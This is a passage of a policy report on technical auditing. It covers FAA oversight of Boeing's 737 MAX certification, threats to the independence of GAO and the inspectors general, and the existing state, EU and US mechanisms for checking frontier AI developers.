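Representative Peter DeFazio had asked the IG whether the FAA had the staff and tools to oversee these companies. Between May 2014 and August 2015, the auditors visited six of the companies, including Boeing, and the FAA offices responsible for them. They picked five of the companies at random and added an engine maker.

They found that the FAA's teams mostly did the minimum, an 18-item checklist every year and a team audit every two years. About half of the 123 findings from team audits at five companies were minor, such as paperwork errors. One company had put its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. Another company and the FAA took more than a year to deal with informal notes in a project folder. Of the 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on the six teams, 44 percent had not completed the minimum number of inspections in fiscal 2014,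 and some were confused about what the minimum was.

The FAA also gave its teams no guidance on how many delegates to check. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 delegates and reviewed the work of nine, partly because of limited resources and travel. The IG's statistician thought almost 60 would have been appropriate. If a tenth of the delegates were doing poor work, a random sample of nine would miss all of them about 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), while a random sample of 60 would almost never miss them all. Of the 411 delegates who worked at the six companies' suppliers, the FAA reviewed only 16, and none of the 101 who were abroad.

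Four of the companies' internal audits had recorded employees' concerns about "undue pressure", which could lead people to rush safety work to meet production schedules. The FAA required companies to send it these audits, but its offices did not consistently use them to decide where to look.

The IG made nine recommendations. One was that the FAA give its teams criteria and tools for identifying the riskiest work, such as innovative designs, so that they could concentrate on it. The FAA agreed and promised to finish by March 31, 2017. The IG also asked for guidance on "the level of sampling" of company personnel, but the FAA instead proposed guidance on "the level of review" of certification functions, which would not require a team to check any particular number of people.

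### How the flight software grew

After the crashes, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao and several members of Congress asked the DOT's inspector general for a factual history of how the FAA had certified the MAX. The resulting report (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2020) provided a detailed timeline and left recommendations for later reports.

Much of the timeline concerns software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020), Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To counter the nose's tendency to rise, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without any action by the pilots.

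The FAA (2022) lists the safety problems in the original design. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, it could repeat its command, and it had too much power over the stabilizer. A faulty sensor could therefore make it push the nose down repeatedly when there was no need to, as happened on both flights that crashed.

The table combines The Columbian's account of the IG's timeline with dates from The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*.

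| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Boeing officials decide at an internal meeting to present MCAS as a modification of an existing system |
| Late 2013 | The FAA has delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing |
| 2016 | Boeing makes MCAS more powerful and extends it to lower speeds |
| Late 2016 | The FAA has delegated 79 of what are now 91 plans |
| March 2017 | The FAA has delegated all 91 plans and certifies the aircraft |
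| October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashes in Indonesia |
| January 2019 | The FAA analyzes MCAS in detail for the first time |
| March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes, and the FAA grounds the aircraft three days later |

Boeing's motive appears in the minutes of the June 2013 meeting. If the FAA regarded MCAS as new, it might require more pilot training, and Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator time. Boeing described MCAS only briefly in early meetings with the FAA. The software was "not an area of emphasis" in the certification, in the IG's words quoted by NDTV, because Boeing had presented it as a limited change to the system that already adjusted the stabilizer.

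In 2016, Boeing's engineers concluded in a revised hazard assessment that a malfunction would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A separate analysis classed the failure of an angle sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. Boeing sent neither document to the FAA. It regarded the sensor analysis as internal, and the FAA's process did not require Boeing to submit it.

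Some people at the FAA knew that MCAS had become more powerful, since the agency's test pilots had flown the new version in 2016. But the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about the change when he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system itself. The official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual did not know either. The FAA therefore gave up direct oversight of the software based on an outdated description.

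### Why certification missed it

Between the timeline and the next report from the DOT Office of Inspector General, the main question shifted from what Boeing had concealed to why the FAA had depended so heavily on Boeing's description. In February 2021, the office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both "followed the established certification process". An auditor who checked only whether they had obeyed the rules would have found little wrong.

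The rules left the manufacturer to identify which changes from an earlier model were significant. Boeing did not include MCAS, so the FAA did not focus on it. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that Boeing's briefings mentioned MCAS's expansion to lower speeds but minimized its importance. Boeing's safety assessment left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. It also arrived only a few months before certification, timing that FAA managers called "not unusual," according to *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* (The Nation Thailand). By then, a serious objection would have delayed an aircraft that airlines were waiting for.

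The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegates had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers, one for every 60 delegates. When the office finally asked detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, its staff concluded that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how the software worked. Their report was still with managers when the second aircraft crashed, and the managers never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

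The Senate Commerce Committee's staff concluded in a separate investigation that senior FAA leaders "may have obstructed" the IG's review. The staff also found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the MAX. This suggests that the FAA still depended on Boeing for evidence about the assumption that had failed.

### What the FAA has changed since

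The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 report. They covered guidance on how quickly pilots react, a process for manufacturers to tell the FAA about changes to safety assessments, and a review of conflicts of interest among engineers who decide a design's details and also evaluate it for the FAA. The FAA planned to act on one recommendation by the end of March 2021 and on the rest between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

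Two recommendations were still open in June 2026, after the last of those dates. One asks the FAA to update the rule for new versions of existing aircraft so that it deals with new technology, which it had failed to do with MCAS. The other would make the group that helps set pilot training requirements document its approvals and flight tests. The FAA was also years late with the risk tools it had promised in 2015, and a federal database still listed the recommendation for them as open in May 2024.

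The IG has continued to audit the FAA's work on Boeing. In 2023 it found that the FAA had followed its normal procedures for assessing risk when responding to the crashes, but it saw room for improvement, HSToday reported. The FAA received early flight data the day after the Ethiopian crash but could not easily compare them with the more detailed Lion Air data, according to Airlinerwatch (2023). The FAA accepted all seven of the IG's recommendations in the 2023 report.

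The next audit covered production of the 737 and 787. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 more recommendations and found that the FAA was still struggling with complaints of undue pressure inside Boeing. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the IG called the FAA's oversight "not effective" and found that the agency was not using data to choose what to audit. The auditors had begun this work before a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

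The FAA has meanwhile returned some of Boeing's authority. In July 2026 it said Boeing could again issue the certificates that declare individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft safe to fly. It had taken this power away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA had done the final checks in alternating weeks since September 2025 and had made similar findings.

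This trial was sensible but not very demanding, because Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would compare the results. The FAA could have learned more by reinspecting some aircraft that Boeing had passed, without telling Boeing in advance which ones. In addition, a final check tests whether an aircraft matches its approved design. Every MAX with the original MCAS could have passed, because the fault was in the design.

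On November 20, 2026, the IG announced an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in the United States and abroad. The IG's last audit devoted to the suppliers was in 2008, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Did the early warning work?

Defenders of the IG system can point out that its auditors identified the right weakness in time. The 2015 report appeared almost 17 months before the FAA certified the MAX. The auditors had visited Boeing, seen that the FAA spent its time on paperwork, and urged the agency to concentrate on innovative designs. On this view, the auditors did their job and the FAA failed to act on their advice.

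The FAA certified the MAX on March 8, 2017, and its deadline for producing the risk tools was March 31, so it could have met the deadline without affecting the MAX. Even if the tools had been ready earlier, they might not have helped, because they would have needed information about which systems were risky, and for the MAX that information came from Boeing. A team that ranked the MAX's systems using Boeing's description would probably have put MCAS near the bottom. The 2015 recommendations did not address what to do when a company understates the importance of a change.

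A relevant warning is also easy to find after a disaster. The IG's criticisms applied to the whole program and gave Congress no reason to worry about the MAX in particular.

The 2015 audit could not have found the change that made MCAS more powerful, because the auditors finished in August 2015 and Boeing made the change in 2016. Critics can still argue that the IG system failed, because its warnings were about checklists and staffing and did not address the dangerous design.

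But the auditors could have tested the process more directly by tracing a few recent design changes at each company from its internal hazard analysis to the FAA's file, checking at every stage who had received what information. This might have shown that companies had not shared some hazard analyses, or that only the test pilots had been told about a late change. Either finding would have given the FAA a more specific problem to fix than a lack of risk-based oversight.

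The critics are right that the audit did not protect passengers from this fault. Its findings about the FAA were still accurate, and the IG has had to repeat many of them. In 2021 the IG found that the FAA had not yet implemented risk-based oversight of delegates, and in 2024 that the FAA was not using data to target its audits of Boeing. A second-level audit can show that a regulator's approval deserves less trust than the public gives it, but Congress would need other evidence to know whether the product is safe.

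### What to ask when companies certify themselves

The same weaknesses could appear in any scheme that relies on people a company pays. These may be its own staff, as at Boeing, or outside firms like those a US bill of July 2026 would license to assess AI developers. An auditor should find out who selects these verifiers, who pays them and who can replace them.

Boeing's delegates judged their employer's product, and the IG documented cases of managers pressing them to approve work "without sufficient time to perform a review". A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing General Electric's engines to pass those tests. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.61 million in penalties, partly over allegations that it had pressured or interfered with delegates (AIN's *Boeing To Pay $6.61 million in FAA Penalties* (2021)).

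An outside firm doesn't report to the company's managers, but it can lose the contract. The auditor should therefore check whether companies dropped any verifiers after an unfavorable finding, and whether any findings became more favorable between the draft and the final report. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning the verifiers itself and charging the company a fee.

The auditor also needs to know which changes trigger a new review, and who decides. If the company only has to report "significant" changes, it can do what Boeing did with MCAS. Triggers that leave less room for judgment are safer. For an aircraft, they could include any increase in a system's power, any extension to new flight conditions, and any internal analysis that finds a more serious hazard. If Boeing had obeyed such a rule, the FAA would have had to review MCAS again in 2016. Notice of a change should go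 to everyone who relied on the old description, including the people who decide on training and delegation.

For AI systems, the triggers might include further training, weaker filters or access to new tools. A chatbot given control of a web browser can do things that an earlier review didn't cover, even if the model is the same. The rule should also cover assumptions about people. Boeing's safety case depended on pilots reacting within four seconds, and a developer's might depend on staff noticing misuse and suspending the account within an hour. If the developer cuts staff, the earlier approval may no longer be justified.

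The FAA now uses Technical Advisory Boards to give a second review to new technology and to features whose failure could be catastrophic. These boards also check whether the right FAA offices took part in the certification, according to an FAA description quoted by Union College. The FAA used one to recertify the MAX. Such a board might have noticed that the test pilots and the safety engineers had different versions of MCAS in mind.

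Finally, somebody has to sample the verifiers' work, and the auditor should understand what the sample can find. Sampling detects common faults well. An alert that should have warned pilots when two angle sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft, and Boeing concealed this for over a year. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House transportation committee and its aviation panel, asked the IG to examine why the FAA had not acted against Boeing over the alert. An inspector who tested it on three aircraft chosen at random would have had a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99).

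Sampling is much worse at finding a single dangerous decision. If the FAA had chosen 10 of the MAX's 91 certification plans at random for a full review, it would have had an 11 percent chance of picking any particular plan, such as one that covered MCAS. A regulator therefore needs random checks to learn how reliable its verifiers are, and strict triggers to bring the most dangerous changes to its attention.

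## Publication, follow-up and the auditor's independence

Public auditors can seldom order anyone to act. The FAA, for example, accepted its inspector general's advice in 2015 but was still years behind on part of it at the start of the 2020s. Auditors depend on publishing their findings and on readers believing them, so an official who dislikes a finding can try to limit what the public sees, ignore the advice, or weaken the office that gave it.

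### From draft to published report

GAO sends a draft to the audited agency before publishing. Federal law generally limits the comment period to 30 days, unless the agency shows that a longer one would probably make the report more accurate. GAO can publish even if the agency never replies. GAO prints the agency's letter and responds to the main objections in the text, so readers of the 2008 radiation detector report could compare Homeland Security's defense of its small samples with GAO's answer.

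Agencies also send GAO "technical comments", which correct points of detail. GAO incorporates these as it sees fit and does not normally publish them. They catch real mistakes, but in a report about a test, the most important disagreement may be over a detail, such as which runs counted, and readers of the final version can't see what changed.

An inspector general (IG) must post an audit report online within three days of giving the final version to the head of the agency. Since December 2022, the law has also required an IG who names a company in an audit to give that company 30 days from publication to respond in writing, and then to add the response to the report. An AI developer named in such an audit could therefore answer in public but could not use its right of reply to delay the report.

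Classified information complicates publication because the agency that classified it decides what the public may read. The auditor issues a full report for people with clearance and a shorter one for everyone else. The public version of OTA's 1988 missile defense study omitted three chapters for this reason. A presidential order forbids officials to classify something merely to hide an error or avoid embarrassment, but an auditor who suspects them of doing so must dispute the classification before publishing.

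### What the implementation rate measures

After GAO makes a recommendation, the head of the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about it. GAO lists each recommendation on its website as open, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. Roughly 5,000 have been open at any one time in recent years.

GAO's implementation rate is the share of its recommendations from four years earlier that agencies have carried out. GAO allows four years because agencies often need that long to change a system or a rule. The rate was between about 70 and 77 percent in the years up to fiscal 2024, below its target of 80 percent.

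GAO also publishes an estimate of the money its work has saved. For fiscal 2024 it claimed $67.5 billion, or about $76 for every dollar of its budget. GAO's staff identify changes that Congress or an agency made in response to their work, estimate the financial effect, and subtract the costs. The estimates are usually based on figures from the agency or the Congressional Budget Office. Staff can count several years of savings from one change, so a single large decision can make up most of a year's total.

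Neither number measures whether GAO's technical judgments were right. Canceling the radiation monitors would have saved the same amount if the monitors had worked perfectly. The implementation rate counts recommendations that agencies carry out, even if the advice was bad or they carried it out in a way that achieved little. For example, if an auditor accepted the FAA's looser guidance on reviewing delegates, the implementation rate would rise even if nobody checked more delegates.

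Mistakes do not lower the rate either. GAO rejected the television footage of the Patriot for reasons that a panel of physicists later found largely unconvincing, and no recommendation was reopened as a result. To find out how good an auditor's technical judgment is, someone would have to compare the conclusions in its old reports with what came out later. GAO would do well on the 2007 detector tests and less well on the 2008 ones.

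The four-year wait is also awkward for AI. A developer would probably have retired the model long before GAO scored the advice.

### The Orion heat shield

An auditor can sometimes have an effect by publishing what an agency already knows. In late 2022, NASA's Artemis I mission sent the Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. Orion's heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away gradually during reentry. On this flight, pieces of the charred layer broke off. NASA officials said publicly in March 2023 that the shield had not worn as predicted, but they did not publish close-up photographs of the damage.

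In May 2024, NASA's inspector general published a report on whether the agency was ready for Artemis II, the program's first flight with astronauts. On the earlier uncrewed flight, Artemis I, material had come away from the heat shield in more than 100 places, and photographs in the report showed the cavities. The auditors also described unexpected melting and erosion in bolts that pass through the shield, and power disruptions during the flight. They recommended that NASA make sure it understood the cause of the heat shield damage before launching a crew.

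NASA accepted this but complained that some of the recommendations were redundant because its engineers were already doing the work. The complaint was partly fair. NASA had postponed Artemis II in January 2024, in part to investigate the shield, so the report did not prompt the investigation. The auditors had neither discovered nor explained the damage, but their report let outsiders see how bad it was. Previously, outsiders had known only that the shield had worn unexpectedly. An engineer outside NASA could ask much better questions after seeing a photograph of a hole than after reading that performance had varied from the model.

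NASA announced its explanation in December 2024. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, climbed partly out of it, and then made its final descent. Between the two dips, heat inside the Avcoat kept producing gas, but the outer layer was not porous enough to let it escape, and the pressure cracked the material. NASA's earlier ground tests had missed this because they used higher heating rates than Orion experienced in that part of the flight, and at those rates the char formed in a way that let the gas out. An auditor checking those tests might easily have approved them because they were more severe than the actual conditions.

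NASA kept the shield it had already installed on the next capsule and changed the return path to shorten the interval between the dips. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields, argued that NASA still did not understand the cracking well enough to put people on board.

Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026 and returned safely. The shield worked on the new path, but one flight provides little evidence about the margin of safety, because a shield with a one in ten chance of failing would still protect its crew nine times out of ten. The safe return also does not show that the inspector general was wrong, since the inspector general had asked NASA to understand the fault and had not predicted a disaster.

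### How Congress closed OTA

NASA disliked the report on Orion but could not abolish the office that wrote it. Congress can abolish an auditor by cutting off its funding, as it did to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Republicans had won both houses the previous November on a promise of smaller government, and they wanted to start by cutting Congress's own budget.

Critics mainly argued that OTA was redundant, because GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and universities could assess technology if Congress told them to. Others said that OTA's reports were slow and expensive, that some were biased, and that the office answered to only a few members. The last complaint mattered politically because OTA worked mainly for committee leaders, so most members had never asked it for anything and had little reason to defend it.

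Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment considered its reports comprehensive and balanced. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who had run the glass company Corning, led its defense in the House and argued that Congress was cutting off its own source of unbiased knowledge about science. The House voted to keep a smaller version of the office, but the final law provided only enough money to close it.

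What happened after OTA closed weakened the argument that it duplicated others' work. GAO did not produce its first technology assessment until 2002, so for seven years no one working for Congress did the work that OTA was said to duplicate. GAO then averaged about one assessment a year until 2019. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year, though that count includes background papers and case studies. Closing OTA also saved very little, because its last full budget was about 1 percent of the legislative branch's total cost.

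The critics had a stronger case about speed, and a less popular office would have struggled to survive any budget cut. Some of OTA's admirers blame its closure on lasting anger over Carter's "Star Wars" paper, but the office closed 11 years after the paper, and the new majority was looking for things to cut anyway.

OTA's evenly split board made it hard for one party to control what the office published, but the board did not decide the office's funding. In 2019 the House tried to bring OTA back by including $6.0 million for it in a spending bill. That was less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation, and the final law left the money out.

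### The inspectors general dismissed in 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". One of them was Eric Soskin, whom Trump had appointed inspector general of the Department of Transportation. Soskin's office had audited the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

The president may dismiss an inspector general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2022, Congress also required the notice to include detailed reasons specific to that person. Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving this notice.

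Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Ana Reyes, ruled that the president had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. On that reasoning, the rule can delay a dismissal by a month but can't prevent one, and a president who ignores it may face no consequence beyond a court ruling against him.

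An inspector general who can be fired overnight has a reason to be careful about embarrassing the White House, and Congress had passed the notice rule to reduce that pressure. Trump's defenders can point to the precedent of Ronald Reagan, who in 1981 dismissed all the inspectors general he had inherited and later rehired some of them. There is also a serious argument that officials inside the executive branch should answer to the elected president.

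The offices kept working under acting heads, and the IGs as a whole still issued almost 2,000 reports in fiscal 2025, so career staff can evidently carry on without a permanent leader. But we can't tell from the number of reports whether an acting head has avoided a sensitive subject, because nobody outside the office sees which audits it decides not to start.

The vacancies also let the president choose the replacements. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), Senate committees held hearings and votes on nominees for six inspector general posts in one week around the start of December 2026, when Republicans were about to lose their Senate majority. One of the posts, at NASA, had been empty since before the dismissals.

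The White House can also apply pressure by withholding money. In October 2025 its budget office held back funds for CIGIE, the IGs' council. The website where the public can find IGs' reports went offline, along with several IGs' own sites. The budget office released some of the money after two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected.

### GAO's budget

Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter in the mid-1990s, and the losses included the division whose statisticians had reanalyzed the Bigeye tests. A general cut can do particular damage to technical work because specialists are expensive and a committee waiting for an ordinary audit won't notice they are gone.

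In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's appropriation nearly in half, from about $812 million to $415 million. The agency had by then repeatedly found that the Trump administration was illegally withholding money. The Senate refused to go along, and the law that Congress passed that November kept the appropriation where it was. (GAO's total budget of $903 million for fiscal 2026 includes money from other sources.)

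This was a modest victory for GAO. Its appropriation had barely changed since fiscal 2024 while salaries and prices rose, which helps explain why GAO is shrinking. A flat budget can gradually shrink an auditor even after its opponents fail to cut its funding in a single vote.

### The nomination of Eric Ueland

The Comptroller General's 15-year term is meant to outlast any president's time in office. But when Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, the administration that GAO had been criticizing gained a say in who would run it until about 2041. *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the end of his term as a point at which Congress could reassert itself or retreat further.

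The law gives the search for GAO's head to a commission of ten members of Congress. The last commission took more than a year (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). This time the members learned on November 11, a federal holiday, that they had less than 24 hours to suggest names. *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), a letter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites reports that GAO had been told Ueland was the choice and had received his ethics paperwork before the members could reply. Trump nominated him on November 16.

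Ueland is a deputy to Russell Vought, the White House budget director, and is the first top official from that office put forward to lead GAO. The budget office and GAO have been fighting over "impoundment", the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that in September GAO found that the cancellation of $810 million in spending was illegal. Vought replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan".

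A 1974 law lets the Comptroller General sue to make the executive branch release such money. Ueland could therefore have to decide whether to sue his former office over decisions made while he was there. Critics consider this a clear conflict of interest, and the Project On Government Oversight also wants answers about his financial ties to Humana, a large health insurer.

Ueland told senators at his hearing on November 19 that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". He said "I'm not here as a plant" and that he had barely discussed his interest in the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant’*). Unlike a partisan outsider, he spent years on the Senate's staff, including as chief of staff to a majority leader and as Republican staff director of the Budget Committee, so he knows what Congress needs from an audit agency.

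Ueland was less convincing about GAO's past rulings. Before the hearing, Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, had sent him several of GAO's decisions on impoundment. Ueland said he had not reviewed them because he did not want to "prejudge" them, and that he had not been involved in many of the matters they covered. But GAO had already decided these cases, so reading the decisions was different from promising a result in a future case, which nominees normally avoid. Reading them would not have committed him to agreeing with them.

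Two former heads of GAO opposed the way the White House chose him: Dodaro and David Walker, who had sued over Cheney's energy task force. In *To appoint the next comptroller general of the United States* (Dodaro, 2026), they and the columnist Steve Hanke wrote that the law requires the commission to have a role. Another 540 former employees signed a letter warning that if one party sees GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss."

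That warning applies especially to technical audits. Most members of Congress can't check a calculation of how often a Patriot hit its target, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who did it. A developer unhappy with an audit of its model would find it much easier to attack the auditor's politics than to publish its own test records.

The committee approved Ueland on December 1 by 8 to 7, along party lines. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (2026) reports that the chairman, Rand Paul, praised GAO's objectivity but said waste and fraud had worsened under its last leader. He blamed Congress for not acting on GAO's recommendations. If he is right, replacing the head of GAO would not fix the waste and fraud. He did not explain why the commission had never met.

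Two Republicans had doubts. John Curtis first called the nomination too partisan, then said he would vote yes after Ueland promised to protect GAO's independence (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*, 2026). Thom Tillis, who is retiring, refused to let the Senate confirm Ueland as part of a group of nominees. He said on December 2 that he objected to the process, not to Ueland himself (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026). In November he had gone further, saying he couldn't imagine that Ueland would withstand pressure from the people who had put him there.

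Senate leaders then dropped Ueland from the group. As of December 4 they had not held a floor vote, and holding one would use some of the little time left in the session, as Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) explains. If they run out of time, Maggie Hassan, who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for someone both parties can support.

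### Which protections held

The table compares the legal protections. The column for inspectors general covers those whom the president appoints.

| Protection | Head of GAO | Inspectors general | Director of OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The president, after a congressional commission recommends candidates; the Senate confirms | The president; the Senate confirms | A congressional board split equally between the parties |
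| Term | 15 years, not renewable | No fixed term at most agencies | Up to six years |
| Removal | Impeachment, or a joint resolution of Congress for listed causes such as neglect of duty | The president, after 30 days' notice with reasons | The board |
| Money | Yearly appropriation | Yearly appropriation, with a separate budget line | Yearly appropriation |

The rule that only Congress can remove a Comptroller General protected GAO's head from dismissal by Trump. Dodaro served his full term, including almost a year in which GAO repeatedly accused the administration of breaking the law. The notice rule for inspectors general failed because the president ignored it and the court that found a violation would not reinstate them. A removal rule protects officials much better if it limits the permitted reasons for removal and lets a court reinstate them.

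A fixed term protects an audit office only until the term ends. The 15-year term of GAO's head protected the office in 2025, but it also made the 2026 nomination more consequential, because a poor choice would be secure in the job for 15 years.

The appointment commission has failed so far. Peters noted that all three previous searches under the 1980 law had produced a nominee with bipartisan support, but the law relies on congressional leaders to convene the commission, and nobody has forced them to. An objection from one retiring senator and a crowded calendar have held up the nomination instead, but these are poor substitutes for a rule. Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* that Chuck Schumer has promised a bipartisan search once Democrats control the Senate. A later majority could skip the search again.

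In September 2026, before the nominee was known, more than a dozen organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Public Citizen, asked Congress to remove the president from the process of choosing GAO's head (Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO chief* (2026)). Congress made a similar change in 2023 for the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings.

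The idea of having Congress appoint the Comptroller General goes back to the 1970s, when the White House objected because GAO still performed some executive functions. The 1980 law was a compromise. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the Comptroller General answers to Congress and so may not exercise executive power, which weakened the case for letting the president choose. However, the Court has also held that congressional appointees may not bring lawsuits to enforce the law on the public's behalf. An agency could therefore argue that a Comptroller General appointed by Congress had no power to sue it for records or withheld money.

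All three bodies are least protected against budget cuts. OTA had a balanced board and a director appointed for a term, but neither helped once Congress stopped its funding. GAO avoided a similar loss in 2025 because the two houses disagreed, and an IG's separate budget line lets Congress see a cut but does not prevent one. Congress has given some other agencies a safer source of money. The main federal bank regulators, for example, pay for their supervision largely through fees and other income that do not depend on a yearly vote. Fees would make a technical auditor harder to defund, but the auditor would have to be sure that the companies paying them could not withhold the money or choose a rival auditor.

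## What current law lets anyone check at frontier AI developers

Secure funding and an independent head don't give an audit office the right to see evidence. General audit law gives GAO and the inspectors general few ways to examine a private AI company, so most checks on frontier developers now depend on newer rules written for AI. Three US states have passed such laws, the European Commission can demand information and test models, and an office in the US Commerce Department tests models under voluntary agreements.

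| Regime | Who checks | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker may see | What becomes public | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody outside the company has to | Not applicable | The state receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The developer's framework and a report on each new model | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
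| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office | The state picks the staff | What developers must report, plus anything the office's rules add | Frameworks, model reports and the office's annual report | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | A private auditor | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
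| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | No duty to publish an evaluation | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US voluntary agreements | Government testers | The government | Whatever the company agrees to | No fixed rule | No penalty |

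### Three state laws, one with audits

The state laws closely resemble each other, apart from Illinois's audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a frontier AI framework.

California's law relies on disclosure. With each new model, a large developer has to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could apparently comply by reporting that none were. The state attorney general can sue over a false statement, but someone first has to discover that it is false. That person will often be an employee, so the law's whistleblower protections may do more to expose false claims than the required reports do.

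New York comes closer to having a public checker. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules. A new office there will assess large developers and report every year, according to Government Technology. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies. How much the office can verify will depend on the rules it writes and on whether it can hire people who understand the models.

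Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to check whether the developer has met the law's transparency requirements and followed its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest but do less to address an auditor's interest in being rehired the next year.

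The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention interviews or direct access to the model. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid taking notes or copies. It has good reasons to protect its secrets, but an auditor without copies may be unable to show later what a finding was based on.

State officials may not see the full report either. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and it can also redact the version it gives officials who ask for the report. Officials would have trouble finding out whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing result. A developer that skipped the audit would face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time, which might be less than a thorough audit costs.

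Even a perfect Illinois audit would check only compliance, not whether the framework was strict enough.

### The Commission can test a model itself

The EU's AI Act gives a public body much stronger powers than the state laws do. Since August 2, 2026, Article 91 has let the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts to do this and can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

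The Act presumes that a model poses such large-scale risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations because of what they can do.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 percent of its yearly revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A similar power would have helped American auditors when the Department of Veterans Affairs gave its inspector general inaccurate data on staff training.

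These powers are weaker for models that a developer still uses only internally, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. Providers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office is a regulator inside the Commission and lacks the independence of GAO's head. Someone outside the office would have to notice if it relied too readily on a company's evidence.

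### Testing by agreement

The US government gets access to unreleased models mostly through voluntary agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since made agreements too.

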